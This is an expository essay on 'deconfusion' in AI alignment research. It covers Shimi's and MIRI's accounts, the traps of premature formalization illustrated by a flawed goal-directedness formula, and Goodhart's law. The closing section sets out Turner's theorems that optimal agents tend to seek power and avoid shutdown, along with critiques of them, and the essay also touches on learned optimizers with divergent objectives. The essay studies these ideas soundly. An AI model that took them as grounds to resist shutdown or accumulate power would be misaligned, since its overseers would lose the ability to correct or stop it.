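# Adam Shimi on deconfusion and the traps of formalization in alignment research

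## What deconfusion means, at MIRI and in Shimi's account

Deconfusion is research that replaces a muddled concept with one that people can reason with. The word comes from work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Arguments in that field depend heavily on words such as "agent", "goal" and "optimization", but researchers who use them daily often cannot define them exactly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that took up alignment around 2003, popularized the term "deconfusion" in 2018 as a name for its own kind of research.

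An obvious way to clear up a concept is to formalize it, that is, to state it as a mathematical definition or formula. Adam Shimi earned a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing, the study of what networks of communicating computers can and cannot do, before moving to alignment research. In 2021 he proposed his own definition of deconfusion, less tied to mathematics than MIRI's and with more emphasis on purpose, and warned that formalizing too early can mislead.

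### MIRI's version

In MIRI's research update, Nate Soares (2018), then the institute's executive director, described deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Other staff wrote parts of the update.

Soares's example is infinity. When he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. By his account, the best mathematicians of 1700 had thoughts no more coherent than that. In the late nineteenth century, Georg Cantor began to compare infinite collections by pairing off their members, which explains how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity. If eight new items are added at the head of an endless list and every old item moves down eight places, the new list still pairs off one to one with the original. Subtraction fails because taking an endless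 collection away from an endless collection can leave nothing, eight items or endlessly many, so "infinity minus infinity" has no definite value. By the age of twenty, Soares had learned these concepts and no longer talked nonsense about infinity, though he didn't have Cantor's ability. He concluded that deconfusion can pass from the person who achieves it to people who could not have done the work themselves.

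Soares argued that in some cases a researcher held mostly correct intuitions for a long time, but the field began to build on them quickly only after someone had formalized them and other people could receive them intact. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, invented a formal language for it and expressed its content in three lines. Archimedes, similarly, did useful work in calculus some two thousand years before anyone formalized it. Formalization succeeded in all of these cases, so they don't show how often it fails.

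MIRI argues for deconfusion in AI safety by analogy with evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any model to guide it, and people ended up pursuing things that had merely gone along with reproductive success. They like ice cream, for example, and use birth control. AI developers could similarly train ever more capable systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a program step by step to improve its score, with no coherent idea of what it means to "aim" an "optimizer" at a task. The resulting system's internal targets could then differ from the ones they trained it on. Soares admitted that he could not explain "aim" and "optimizer" himself without taking care to avoid nonsense.

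Soares also gave a smaller example. A program that plays Go seems to pose no danger of taking over the world, however much computing power it gets, because it reasons about a board rather than the world. But he could not say why a hunter-gatherer with confused thoughts about a forest full of spirits counts as reasoning about the world and a chess program does not. He thought much of the work would remain until researchers could name the alignment problem precisely. He also believed that clear concepts spread better. He recalled that in 1998 conversations about AI risk kept returning to the same points, and that machine-learning researchers started to take the subject seriously only after its main proponents had clarified their own ideas.

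In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) examined the MIRI agenda behind the update, which is research on how an ideal reasoner would operate when it is part of the world it reasons about. They wrote that how this research helps with alignment "has been vague", and that people on both sides of the debate were arguing about different things. They separated four arguments for the research. The most modest is that it produces some useful understanding along the way. The stronger deconfusion argument is that there is no hope of aligning advanced AI without becoming less confused about agency, and that becoming less confused will help people avoid, detect and fix safety problems, even if no precise theory results.

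The remaining two arguments do require a precise theory. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict, to their satisfaction, how the AI system x will act. The "precise specification" argument is that such a theory would let developers build at least one advanced system for which P(x) holds (∃x P(x)). The "prediction" argument is far more ambitious, because it claims that P(x) would hold for every system, including those that developers build by methods they do not understand (∀x P(x)).

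Rice and Manheim report replies to the deconfusion argument from two alignment researchers. Richard Ngo pointed out that work on the safety of present-day machine learning also reduces confusion, so MIRI's agenda may not be the best way to do it. Rohin Shah's objection was more fundamental. He argued that several steps, each depending on the one before, separate a theory of agency from a working AI system, and that an imprecise theory can support at most one of them. If he is right, clearer thinking that stops short of a precise theory adds little safety, and Shah doubted that MIRI would ever reach a precise one. Shimi's whole account, however, depends on half-clear concepts being worth having, at least for some purposes.

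MIRI (2024) announced in June that its Agent Foundations team would leave and continue as independent researchers, because Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results in time.

### Always an application

By then people outside MIRI were using the word too. The *Deconfusion* topic page on LessWrong, the forum where much alignment research appears, gives the word a narrow sense, which refers to MIRI's branch of research, and a broad sense, which applies in any domain. The page also lists Shimi's "Looking Deeper at Deconfusion" (13 June 2021), which argues for something close to the broad sense. Shimi defines deconfusion as "the process of dissolving confusion" by reducing what one is thinking about to better understood ideas, "with an application in mind".

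Some early readers objected to the last clause, saying that not all deconfusion has an application. Shimi comes from a theoretical field himself and knew how tired theorists are of inventing practical uses for their work. His answer is that anything can count as an application, including a component that an alignment proposal needs, the advancement of knowledge, or plain curiosity. He says he is only making explicit an input that is always there. The clause therefore excludes nothing, but it does give the work a direction, because the researcher looks for the version of the intuition that helps with the purpose at hand rather than for the essence of a concept. However, the undated wiki page *Deconfusion*, on agent foundations, notes that research towards deconfusion is often contrasted with research towards practical application.

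Shimi's main test case was goal-directedness, the degree to which a system acts as if it were pursuing a goal. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) had explained why it matters. According to a common argument for AI risk, a very intelligent system with even a slightly wrong goal will end up working against people. This argument applies only to systems that pursue goals over the long term, and it is unclear which systems do. Shah imagined two players of tic-tac-toe. One searches through the possible continuations and picks the move that does best against the best replies, while the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically, yet only the searching player seems to be trying to win. If the rule is reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching player still plays perfectly, but the table loses to almost anybody. Shah concluded that when people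 ascribe a goal to a system, they mean to predict what it will do in situations that are new to it.

Shimi's change of mind shows what an application adds. He first argued for starting from philosophical intuitions about goal-directedness and leaving the risk arguments for later. In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* (2021), he retracted this, thanking the alignment researcher John Wentworth for pushing him, and worked through several uses of the concept to see what each requires.

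One use of the concept is to explain convergent subgoals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, which are useful for almost any final goal. For this use, high goal-directedness must be a necessary condition for having such subgoals, though it need not be sufficient. A definition therefore fails if it counts a system that fights for its survival as barely goal-directed. Another use is to replace the optimal policy, the best possible way of acting, as a model of an AI with goals. Nobody builds optimal policies for complicated tasks, and even AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was not optimal. For this use, the concept has to include merely competent agents, such as an average chess player who is really trying to win. Someone working from intuition alone might never have noticed either requirement, and Shimi says that ignoring applications had led him into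 tangents with no way to check whether they were relevant.

In *danger of suggestive terminology*, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, finds something weird about people who worry over "goal-directed optimizers", are not sure what those are, and therefore decide to work on deconfusion. He seems to suspect that the worry came from the words in the first place. Working toward an application gives some protection against this, since one may find that no coherent concept would make the argument work. But the protection is only partial, because the applications come from risk arguments that use the same vocabulary.

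### Six symptoms of confusion

What does it mean to be confused about a concept? Shimi considers the idea that it means lacking a mathematical model and rejects it as too strong, since people have no mathematical model of many things about which they are not confused at all. He prefers to start from Soares's phrase, and in particular from the word "accidentally". Confusion seldom declares itself. There is a nagging feeling, and anyone who could state the trouble crisply would already have begun to remove it. So instead of a formula he offers what he calls an extensive definition, a definition by a list of examples. He states his six examples in general terms, but goal-directedness supplies a case of each:

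- Incoherence, or saying one thing now and the opposite later. A person may hold that goal-directedness is purely a matter of behaviour, and then look at two tic-tac-toe players with identical moves and call only one of them goal-directed.
- Too many threads: the intuitions are so varied that they do not pull together into a core. Researchers have tied goal-directedness to the kind of goal a system has, to how well the goal explains its behaviour, to adaptation, to long-range planning and to efficiency.
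- The self motte-and-bailey. In the ordinary motte-and-bailey fallacy a speaker makes a bold claim and, under attack, pretends to have meant a modest one in the same words. Shimi's version is doing this to oneself. "It pursues a goal" can mean that people know so little about a system that a goal is their best guess at what it will do, or it can mean that the goal predicts its behaviour with great precision. Shah raised the possibility that the argument for AI risk borrows its force from the second meaning when only the first is in hand.
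- Underdeterminacy, where intuitions cover only a small part of the cases. A footballer has a goal and the ball does not, but what about a thermostat? The philosopher Daniel Dennett was willing to treat one as having beliefs and desires. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) is an attempt to analyse the whole range from simple dynamical systems to organisms and large language models, and for much of that range few people have any firm intuition.
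- Cruxless disagreement, in which the parties never find the point on which their dispute turns. Shah had regarded approval-directed agents, AI systems that do what a human overseer would approve of, as not goal-directed. A commenter asked in what sense doing what somebody else likes is not a goal. Both had the same machine in mind, so no fact about it could settle the question. Shah later gave up the label and still thought that there was an important distinction.
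- Language inadequacy: the available words cut the world in the wrong places. The standard vocabulary for goals is the utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history of the world according to how desirable it is. But take any system whatever, and let u(h) = 1 if h is the history that the system in fact brings about and u(h) = 0 otherwise. The system maximizes u, and so does a rock. Describing systems as utility maximizers therefore does not, without some further restriction, separate those with goals from those without.

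Shimi's sense of confusion excludes that of a student who hasn't yet read the textbook, because the answers exist and the student only has to learn them. He therefore doesn't count most distillation, the explaining of known results to newcomers, as deconfusion. Soares's story about infinity fits this definition poorly. By Shimi's standard, Cantor and his successors did the deconfusing, and Soares was learning what they had already worked out when he studied infinity between the ages of ten and twenty.

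### Handles, languages and translations

For Shimi, dissolving a confusion means explaining the confusing thing using what one already understands. He distinguishes three products of this work. The main one, which he calls a handle, is an account of the concept in clearer terms, which people can then work with, criticize and change.

Handles come in many grades, and an extensive definition is at the modest end. A story can also be a handle, since telling how an AI disaster unfolds forces the teller to fix at least some elements of the scenario. A definition in terms of simpler and less confused concepts is more informative. Shimi thinks it may be enough to clarify an argument about AI risk, though no programmer could work from it. Formal definitions and computer models that leave something open come next. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) seems to provide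 a good example, a measure that can be computed for a known utility function or for a whole class of candidates. The formulas Shimi tried for goal-directedness are also formal. The highest grade is a formal definition with exactly the right amount of freedom, which Shimi calls the holy grail. He adds that it is easy to write down a formal definition but hard to argue that it captures the concept and that the same argument would not lead equally well to some other definition.

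Shimi has a semi-formal picture of how the grades relate. Each point in a "concept-space" is a pair (M, I), where M is a mathematical model and I is an interpretation that ties its symbols to the world. A handle points to a subset of this space. For a list of examples e₁, …, eₙ, the subset contains every pair that gives the right verdict on all n of them, so a further example can only shrink the subset or leave it unchanged. A full formal definition ideally picks out a single pair. A list and a formula thus both specify a subset, with different precision, and a large subset may be good enough for the application. Shimi's implicit answer to the objection that imprecise theories do not help is that it depends on what one wants the theory for. This may not answer Shah's worry about building safe systems on top of a theory.

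Sometimes handle-building stalls because a basic concept is missing. If this happens once or twice, the researcher can make a handle for that concept, but if it happens constantly, the researcher needs a language, a new set of basic terms in which to build handles. Shimi places several MIRI results here, including Cartesian frames and finite factored sets, two mathematical frameworks by the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant. He also includes *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that contains little mathematics. It divided the alignment problem in a new way by considering what happens when training produces a system that is itself an optimizer with its own objective. Shimi distinguishes a handle from a language by whether the result serves the application as it stands or must first help clarify something else. He suspects that many people think of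 language-building when they hear "deconfusion" because it is the part most common in fundamental science.

The remaining product is a translation, which links the confused subject to a less confused field. The link can range from a loose analogy to an isomorphism, an exact structural match. A good translation lets researchers use an existing language instead of making a new one. Shimi knew of no example from AI alignment.

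Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, suggested to Shimi that deconfusion is like writing a function that one does not yet know how to write. An extensive definition lists the outputs that certain inputs should give. A formal definition is the finished code, or code with parameters still to set if the definition leaves some freedom. Language-building is like reorganizing the existing code until the function becomes easy to write, and translation is like discovering that a library already contains the function in another form. The reason for writing the function also matters, since code written for fun can be a mess that would be unacceptable at work.

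### How much the definition lets in

A commenter asked Shimi whether there was any good alignment research that he did not classify as deconfusion. Shimi replied that a proposed solution to alignment is mostly problem-solving, even if it starts with some deconfusion. His example was recursive reward modeling, a scheme in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Interpretability research, which examines the inner workings of neural networks, may need deconfusion to settle what it is looking for, but not after that. Shimi also excluded Turner's work when it uses an existing formal definition of power to study which systems seek power. He granted that deconfusion nearly always plays some part, because alignment has no shared paradigm that would settle the concepts in advance.

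The reply works, but the definition now separates phases of work rather than whole projects, and the same researcher may move between phases several times in a month. The definition also now depends almost entirely on the word "confusion", for which Shimi has only his list of symptoms. He was open about how provisional this was. He had meant to call the piece "Deconfusing 'Deconfusion'", but dropped the title after a talk with Soares, agreeing that his account had not yet made anyone better at deconfusion and so fell short of its own standard.

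Shimi concedes that handle-building is very close to what philosophers call conceptual engineering, the practice of designing or revising concepts for a purpose rather than analysing what existing ones essentially are. He keeps the word "deconfusion" partly because he thinks conceptual engineering doesn't include language-building and translation, and that hardly anybody would call it engineering to write a story about how an AI system goes wrong. Some alignment researchers also already used "deconfusion" in roughly his sense, and the philosophers' term comes with a long debate that he did not want to take on. All but the point about languages and translations are reasons for preferring a word, rather than differences in the activity itself. Setting the debate aside also has a drawback, since a researcher trying to design concepts for a purpose might have wanted to read it.

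## The first trap: studying a formula in place of the concept

In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021), Shimi describes a mistake that he and other researchers with a mathematical background make. A colleague finds a flaw in an informal argument that had seemed conclusive, or people turn out to disagree about what its terms mean. The researcher remembers working in a field where he could check his results and nobody could later overturn them, and he decides that he should have been formal from the start. He hurriedly writes down a formula for the muddled concept and is relieved that he can now prove things. He then studies the formula's properties without ever thoroughly checking whether it fits the concept.

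Shimi calls this trap obsessive formalization. In moderation, he thinks, the urge to make things mathematical drives all deconfusion. But people wanted to understand the concept, and a theorem about the formula applies to the concept only if the two match. People who rush to formalize also don't take the time to ask what the application requires, a mistake Shimi admits he has made too. His main example of the trap is one of his own posts.

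### Four numbers for every goal

In *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* (2021), Shimi tried to characterize goal-directedness from behaviour alone. He assumed that one could see everything a system would do in each of a finite set of environments, with no limit on computing power. He left for later the question of how to learn the same things from the system's internal structure. An earlier version of the post had offered a "behavioral definition", but in the rewrite he claimed only to have found the numbers needed to study goal-directedness.

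A goal, in this scheme, is a rule that picks out certain states in each environment as the ones to reach. Shimi allows only goals that a shorter program can compute than the shortest program for the system itself. This is meant to rule out the trick by which even a rock maximizes a utility function, since a "goal" that simulates the system and then names wherever it ends up would need too long a program. Each remaining goal gets four numbers between 0 and 1:

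- Complexity is 1 − 1/K, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the goal. It helps to compare goals that do equally well on the other numbers.
- Generalization is the share of starting states from which the system reaches the goal, counting only those from which the goal is reachable at all. Shimi subtracts a correction for goals that random actions would soon reach anyway.
- Efficiency compares the system's speed with the best possible. If the best policy needs 10 steps and the system takes 20, the efficiency is 0.5.
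- Explainability is how well one can account for the system's actions by supposing that it pursues the goal.

Another number measures how well a simple mechanical model without goals predicts the system. The last three factors come from a literature review that Shimi wrote with Joe Collman and Michele Campolo. According to Shah's summary of that review, reproduced in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, one should call a system goal-directed when doing so makes its behaviour easier to explain. The formula for explainability was an attempt to turn that intuition into a number.

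The formula needs a yardstick, which Shimi gets by training a second policy, μ, to pursue the goal. It need not be optimal, only some number of times better than acting at random (he had no idea what number). Training also yields a function q(s, a), the value that μ places on taking action a in state s. If the system takes action aₜ at time step t, its score over T steps is

(1/T) Σₜ [maxₐ q(sₜ, a) − q(sₜ, aₜ)] / maxₐ q(sₜ, a)

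In words, at each step one takes the value of the best action minus the value of the action taken, divides by the value of the best action, and averages over the steps. Shimi averages again over starting states and environments, and picks the policy μ that makes the result largest.

The formula goes wrong even in the easiest case. A system that always takes the best action scores 0, and the score rises as its choices get worse, although Shimi reads a high number as a good explanation. Presumably he meant to subtract the result from 1. Negative values also push the score outside its intended range. Shimi sets the reward at −1 for every step outside the goal, so if the best action leads to the goal in 8 steps and the chosen one in 10, their values are −8 and −10, and the formula gives 2/(−8), or −0.25. These mistakes are easy to fix, but a researcher who is eager to get on to the next post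 tends to miss them, and Shimi was already planning several posts that would use the statistics.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth's criticism was more basic than these slips, and it started with the title. In statistics, a sufficient statistic is a summary of some data that keeps all the information in the data about a given question. If someone tosses a coin 100 times to find out whether it is biased, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic, because the order of the heads adds no information about the bias. To call his numbers sufficient for goal-directedness, Shimi would have had to argue that once they are known, no other fact about the system could add information about how goal-directed it is. Showing that each number is relevant isn't enough. As far as Wentworth could tell, the post did not even attempt this argument. He thought Shimi should try, because an argument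 of that kind would also show whether these were the right numbers.

He then turned to the explainability formula. Suppose that at some step the best action has value 10 and the system takes one with value 8. The formula gives (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2. Now add 90 to every value. The gaps between actions and the preferences they express are unchanged, but the formula gives (100 − 98)/100 = 0.02. Multiplying every value by 10 also preserves the preferences, but leaves the result at (100 − 80)/100 = 0.2. So the measure of how well a goal explains a system depends on an arbitrary choice in how one writes the goal down. The negative values make this worse, because anyone who removes them by adding a constant has to choose which constant to add. Adding 18 to −8 and −10 gives 10 and 8, and adding 108 gives 100 and 98.

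Dividing by the gap between the best and worst actions would fix this defect, because that gap does not change when every value shifts. But Wentworth asked Shimi not to focus on that one issue. The intuition about explanation also doesn't settle whether to weight the average over time steps, or whether to take the logarithm of the values first. Wentworth argued that if several non-equivalent formulas look about equally plausible as measures of a concept, then "at least one of them is wrong", and whoever wrote them down does not yet understand the concept well enough to quantify it. Unless the arguments determine every choice in the formula, it is only a proxy, a measure that tracks the concept in ordinary cases. He compared using such a proxy to judging an AI's actions by how often a human presses an approval button.

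Proxies tend to fail when somebody optimizes against them, which is known as Goodhart's law. If explainability is 1 minus the result, as Shimi intended, the system in the example scores 0.8. Adding a million to every value raises the score to 0.999998 without changing what the system does. Nobody would do this in everyday use, but a search for whatever raises the score might well do it.

Shimi first defended himself by saying that he knew what a sufficient statistic was, which he thought probably made him more guilty, and that he had no argument that his numbers were literally sufficient. He still thought it productive to make the claim because researchers could test it. They could take a question about goals, check whether the numbers were enough to study it, and study what was missing if they weren't. He also asked whether his formulas adequately captured the intuitive properties. Wentworth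 replied that proxies may sometimes be enough to study a question, but that the answer to whether the formulas captured the properties was "definitely 'no'".

The two then talked in private, and Shimi reported that he now agreed. He compared the arguments and constraints that a researcher brings to a concept to a set of equations, and an adequate formalization to a solution. If the equations have many solutions, he argued, it is misleading to call one of them *the* solution. He began working on arguments for generalization, explainability and efficiency that would leave only one solution. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* he called many of his ideas from the past year on goal-directedness and behaviour "confused and confusing".

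I think his first defence deserves a little more credit than he ended up giving it.

Wentworth could add 90 and show exactly where the idea failed only because Shimi had written it as a formula rather than an informal remark about explanation. The damage would have come from building the planned posts on that formula.

Another commenter asked how the numbers related to safety, and whether a lower score was supposed to mean a safer system. He would call every AI agent goal-directed, since people build agents to pursue goals, and he found other measures more useful, such as how far ahead a system plans or how much power it has. Shimi answered that a system with one goal that generalizes far better than any other seemed more at risk of the problems Shah had described. That is a plausible guess, but Shimi had chosen the formulas before working out what they would need to measure for this purpose.

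### Correlation and information

The exchange led Wentworth to write an essay on ad-hoc mathematical definitions, formulas that fit some intuitions about a concept when other, non-equivalent formulas fit them equally well. He illustrates the problem with a story, which he confirmed to a commenter is invented, about early twentieth-century attempts to measure how much information one variable carries about another. Karl Pearson suggests the square of his correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. Bell Telephone engineers building a secure system for the military then make sure that the signal an enemy can see has zero correlation with the secret message, but the enemy reads the messages anyway. Claude Shannon proposes a different measure, mutual information, and the leak stops. The story illustrates how a proxy can fail but is not evidence of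 how often that happens.

A signal can reveal information about a secret even when the correlation between them is zero. Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the visible signal Y be X squared. The correlation is exactly 0 because the cases X = −1 and X = 1 cancel out. But an eavesdropper who sees Y = 0 knows the secret, and one who sees Y = 1 has narrowed it down to two possibilities.

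Mutual information, which Scholarpedia's *Mutual information* describes as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable given knowledge of another, does register the leak. Its formula is

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The pairs (−1, 1) and (1, 1) each contribute ⅓ log₂ 1.5, and the pair (0, 0) contributes ⅓ log₂ 3, which makes about 0.92 bits in all. Shannon's argument for the measure gives the same number by another route. Sending X to somebody who knows nothing takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, on average. A receiver who already knows Y needs nothing a third of the time and one bit otherwise, an average of 0.67. Knowing Y therefore saves 0.92 bits.

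The engineers could have patched their test by requiring that X² and various other functions of the variables be uncorrelated too. That would catch this leak, and a commenter pointed out that requiring this of *all* functions is equivalent to requiring zero mutual information. But Wentworth wanted a way to recognize the better measure before a failure exposed the flaw in the old one.

His answer was to ask whether the arguments for a formula single it out, which is the test Shimi's analogy suggests. Suppose the only requirements are that a measure of information be 0 for independent variables and 1 when the two variables are always equal. Squared correlation meets both, but so does the squared correlation of eˣ and eʸ. In the example above, the first is 0 and the second is about 0.07. The requirements give no reason to prefer either measure, and so no reason to rely on either to keep information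 secret. Shannon's argument about the bits saved does single out one formula, apart from a couple of approximations.

This test has little to do with rigour, since a formula can be right before anybody knows how to make it rigorous, and a rigorous formula can measure the wrong thing. A commenter called the infinitesimals of early calculus ad hoc because they had no rigorous foundation. Wentworth disagreed, saying they were less ad hoc, at least at first, than the limits that replaced them, because they matched the intuitive idea better.

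A dispute over variance in the comments illustrates the test. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is by averaging the squared distances from the mean. One reader thought this ad hoc, since one could just as well average the plain distances. Another replied that the variances of independent variables add up, and that when one adds a great many independent variables of the same kind, their mean and variance are enough to predict how the total will be distributed. The idea of spread doesn't determine which formula to use until one specifies a purpose, in this case predicting large sums.

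### Why should only one formula be right?

A reader asked Wentworth whether it was arbitrary to assume that exactly one measure captures a concept. Wentworth answered that equations can specify more than a single point. The equation x² + y² + z² = 1 specifies a whole sphere, which is enough if one has a sphere in mind. It isn't enough if one has a particular circle in mind, and adding z = 4x − y just to get *some* circle would be ad hoc. He treats vague concepts the same way, matching the intuitive vagueness with a mathematical one, such as a probability.

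This is a good answer, but it softens what he had told Shimi. Several rival formulas may now all belong to the right set, so the fact that there are several doesn't prove that one of them is wrong. The complaint about choosing one without a reason still stands. Explainability also still fails, since nobody thinks that adding 90 to every value should change how well a goal explains a system.

One commenter raised a harder objection to Wentworth's own model case. If a random number X and X + 1 are each run through a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it, the two results share a great deal of mutual information. But if X is deleted, no agent with limited computing power can find or use the link between them. The commenter argued that mutual information therefore counts information nobody can get at, whereas correlation had missed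 information that was there. Another reader defended mutual information because it gives the maximum rate at which one can send a signal through a noisy channel. The first replied that a channel that hashes its input would score perfectly on this measure and still be fairly useless for sending messages.

This hardly matters to the military in the story, because zero mutual information does keep the secret and a test that is too strict only inconveniences them. It matters more to somebody who wants to send a message or build a practical cipher. Modern ciphers rely on computations that are too hard for an attacker, and secrecy definitions based on Shannon's measure are difficult to adapt to attackers with limited computing power. Shannon's argument singles out one formula, but only for a receiver who can compute anything. A researcher can therefore pass the uniqueness test and still have formalized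 a neighbouring concept, if the argument for uniqueness was about something slightly different.

No engineer can guarantee that mutual information is exactly zero, but Wentworth's reply to a similar worry was that small errors are not what makes proxies dangerous. Suppose u measures what one really wants, and a proxy u′ never differs from it by more than ε. The option with the highest u′ then scores at most 2ε lower on u than the best option, because the proxy can undervalue the best option by at most ε and overvalue the chosen one by at most ε. Proxies become dangerous through Goodhart's law when they are accurate in familiar cases but far off in some unfamiliar one, which is where optimization tends to lead. Checking a formula against familiar examples therefore offers limited protection, which is why Wentworth considers the arguments for it so important.

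For goal-directedness, strong enough arguments may not exist. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, Shimi's equations may never have had a single solution.

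## The second trap, and Shimi's safeguards against both

A researcher who keeps checking a formula against the concept can still judge it by the wrong standards. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Shimi warns against judging deconfusion by the qualities mathematicians learn to admire in their own work. He discusses complexity, elegance and generality, and proposes an alternative to each.

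### What mathematicians admire

A formalization should use as much mathematics as the concept and its application require, which is usually undergraduate material. In Shimi's experience, most deconfusion needs only graphs, probability distributions and a little geometry and analysis. But people who know modern mathematics may feel that a serious formalization should use more impressive objects, such as sheaves and simplicial complexes, which students usually learn about in graduate courses.

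He means the mathematics needed to state a definition. Studying the definition afterwards can take far more advanced mathematics, as in number theory. A schoolchild can understand the question of roughly how many prime numbers lie below a given number, but the first proofs of the answer, in 1896, used complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers. Advanced training can therefore help with deconfusion, but mostly after somebody has found a good definition by simpler means.

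Shimi concedes that infra-Bayesianism may be an exception. Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how an agent should learn and act when none of its hypotheses describes the world completely is built on measure theory and functional analysis, which are hardly basic. He suspects the reason lies in its applications, because Kosoy's research is unusually formal and may need more powerful structures. He adds that simpler mathematics might have been enough, and that he doesn't know the theory well enough to judge. If he's right about the applications, the theory still fits his rule, because the application determines how advanced the mathematics is.

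Elegance means doing a lot with a little, without clutter. Shimi welcomes elegance but does not require it, and he prefers accuracy when the two conflict. An elegant model that drops a crucial detail may still serve as a simplified version, as long as people remember what it leaves out. Utility functions show the danger, since they are about as elegant as a definition of a goal can get, but they allow a rock to have goals.

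Mathematicians also like a statement to hold in as many settings and under as few conditions as possible, although Shimi notes that even they often find too much generality distracting. He wants a definition to be as general as its application needs. If the application only involves Euclidean space, it is excessive to move to topological spaces, a much wider class, and look for the exact axioms required. He rarely sees this fault in published work, but he thinks it harms newcomers, who conclude that they must be able to tackle the most general questions before they can contribute.

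A reader asked whether the warnings also apply to drawings and diagrams. Shimi didn't think so, because he doesn't expect drawings to attract people as strongly as formulas do, and nobody holds drawings to mathematical standards.

### Power-seeking by swapping outcomes

As evidence that simple mathematics is enough, Shimi cites three results he considers among the most interesting recent ones in alignment. Wentworth clarified abstraction with causal diagrams and basic probability theory. Scott Garrabrant clarified time and causality with set theory and basic probability theory. Alex Turner's work on power-seeking uses little more than the idea of swapping two labels.

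*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) addresses a dispute about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Some researchers expected intelligent systems trained this way to seek resources and power to achieve whatever objective people gave them. Others replied that a machine need not have a human instinct for power.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two branches. One leads only to outcome A, and the other lets the agent choose later among B, C and D. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and four different rewards are assigned to the outcomes at random. Take any assignment in which A is best, such as A = 9, B = 5, C = 2 and D = 1. Swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D makes that other outcome the best. So each assignment in which the small branch has the best outcome has three partners in which the large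 branch does. No two assignments share a partner, because repeating the swap restores the original. A is best in 6 of the 24 possible assignments. In the other 18, three quarters of the total, the best outcome is in the large branch.

This works only if the agent cares about the future. If it cared only about its next step, it would choose between A and the room that leads to B, C and D, and would pick each option half the time.

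Turner at first proved his results only for rewards drawn independently from the same distribution. He searched on and off for half a year for a way to drop that assumption, then realized that the swap he was already using was enough. The general version allows any starting rewards, or any beliefs about the rewards. If the larger branch contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, at least as many of the reshuffled versions favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. This generality is useful because nobody expects the rewards for a realistic task to be independent.

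This applies to shutdown. Models of this sort often represent being switched off as a single state that, like A, leads to no other state, while staying on keeps other outcomes reachable. So for most ways of assigning rewards, the best plan avoids shutdown.

Turner and his co-authors also defined power itself. The power of a state s is

((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from s onwards by acting perfectly. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E averages over the goals the agent might have. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The entrance to the larger branch has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. Power in this sense is the ability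 to achieve goals in general, which fits the everyday idea that someone who loses a limb or a fortune loses power.

### Whether this is the power people fear

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it supports the argument for catastrophe. That argument requires agents that pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. Power may be useful for many goals even if few agents pursue it, and those that do may stop short of that point. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

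Turner's definition doesn't mention other people. Suppose the agent is certain to value A, which now stands for shutdown, at 1 and everything else at 0. The formula then gives A a power of 1 and the entrance to the larger branch a power of 0, so by this definition an agent that wants to be switched off seeks power by switching itself off. Thorstad notes that the theorems allow this. Turner proved that most ways of reshuffling these rewards reverse the ranking, but the example shows how far the formal notion is from power over people.

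Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also objects to the counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where an agent can move freely but does nothing except count sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going in is usually best. Similarly, if ten ways of counting sheep replace A in the four-outcome example, the best of the thirteen outcomes is a sheep-counting one 10 times in 13. Perhaps agents really would go to Dreamland, in which case the danger is easy to remedy. Or perhaps an intelligent agent would notice that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them alike. But then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, and that applies to the original shutdown argument too.

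This resembles the fault in Shimi's explainability formula, where adding 90 to every value changed the score. In both cases, the answer depends on an arbitrary choice about how to write down the problem. Turner's theorem is still true, but it supports a prediction only if the reshuffled versions of a goal are about as likely as the goal itself.

Thorstad argues that they often are not. In his example, he meets an old lady at a crossing and values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more ways to rearrange the values so that they favour crime, but none of this makes him more likely to commit a crime. The comparison is partly fair, but it assumes that training shapes an AI system's values about as reliably as a decent upbringing shapes a person's, and much of the disagreement in alignment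 is about whether it does. Turner himself had granted in 2021 that designers are far more likely to specify some reward functions than others.

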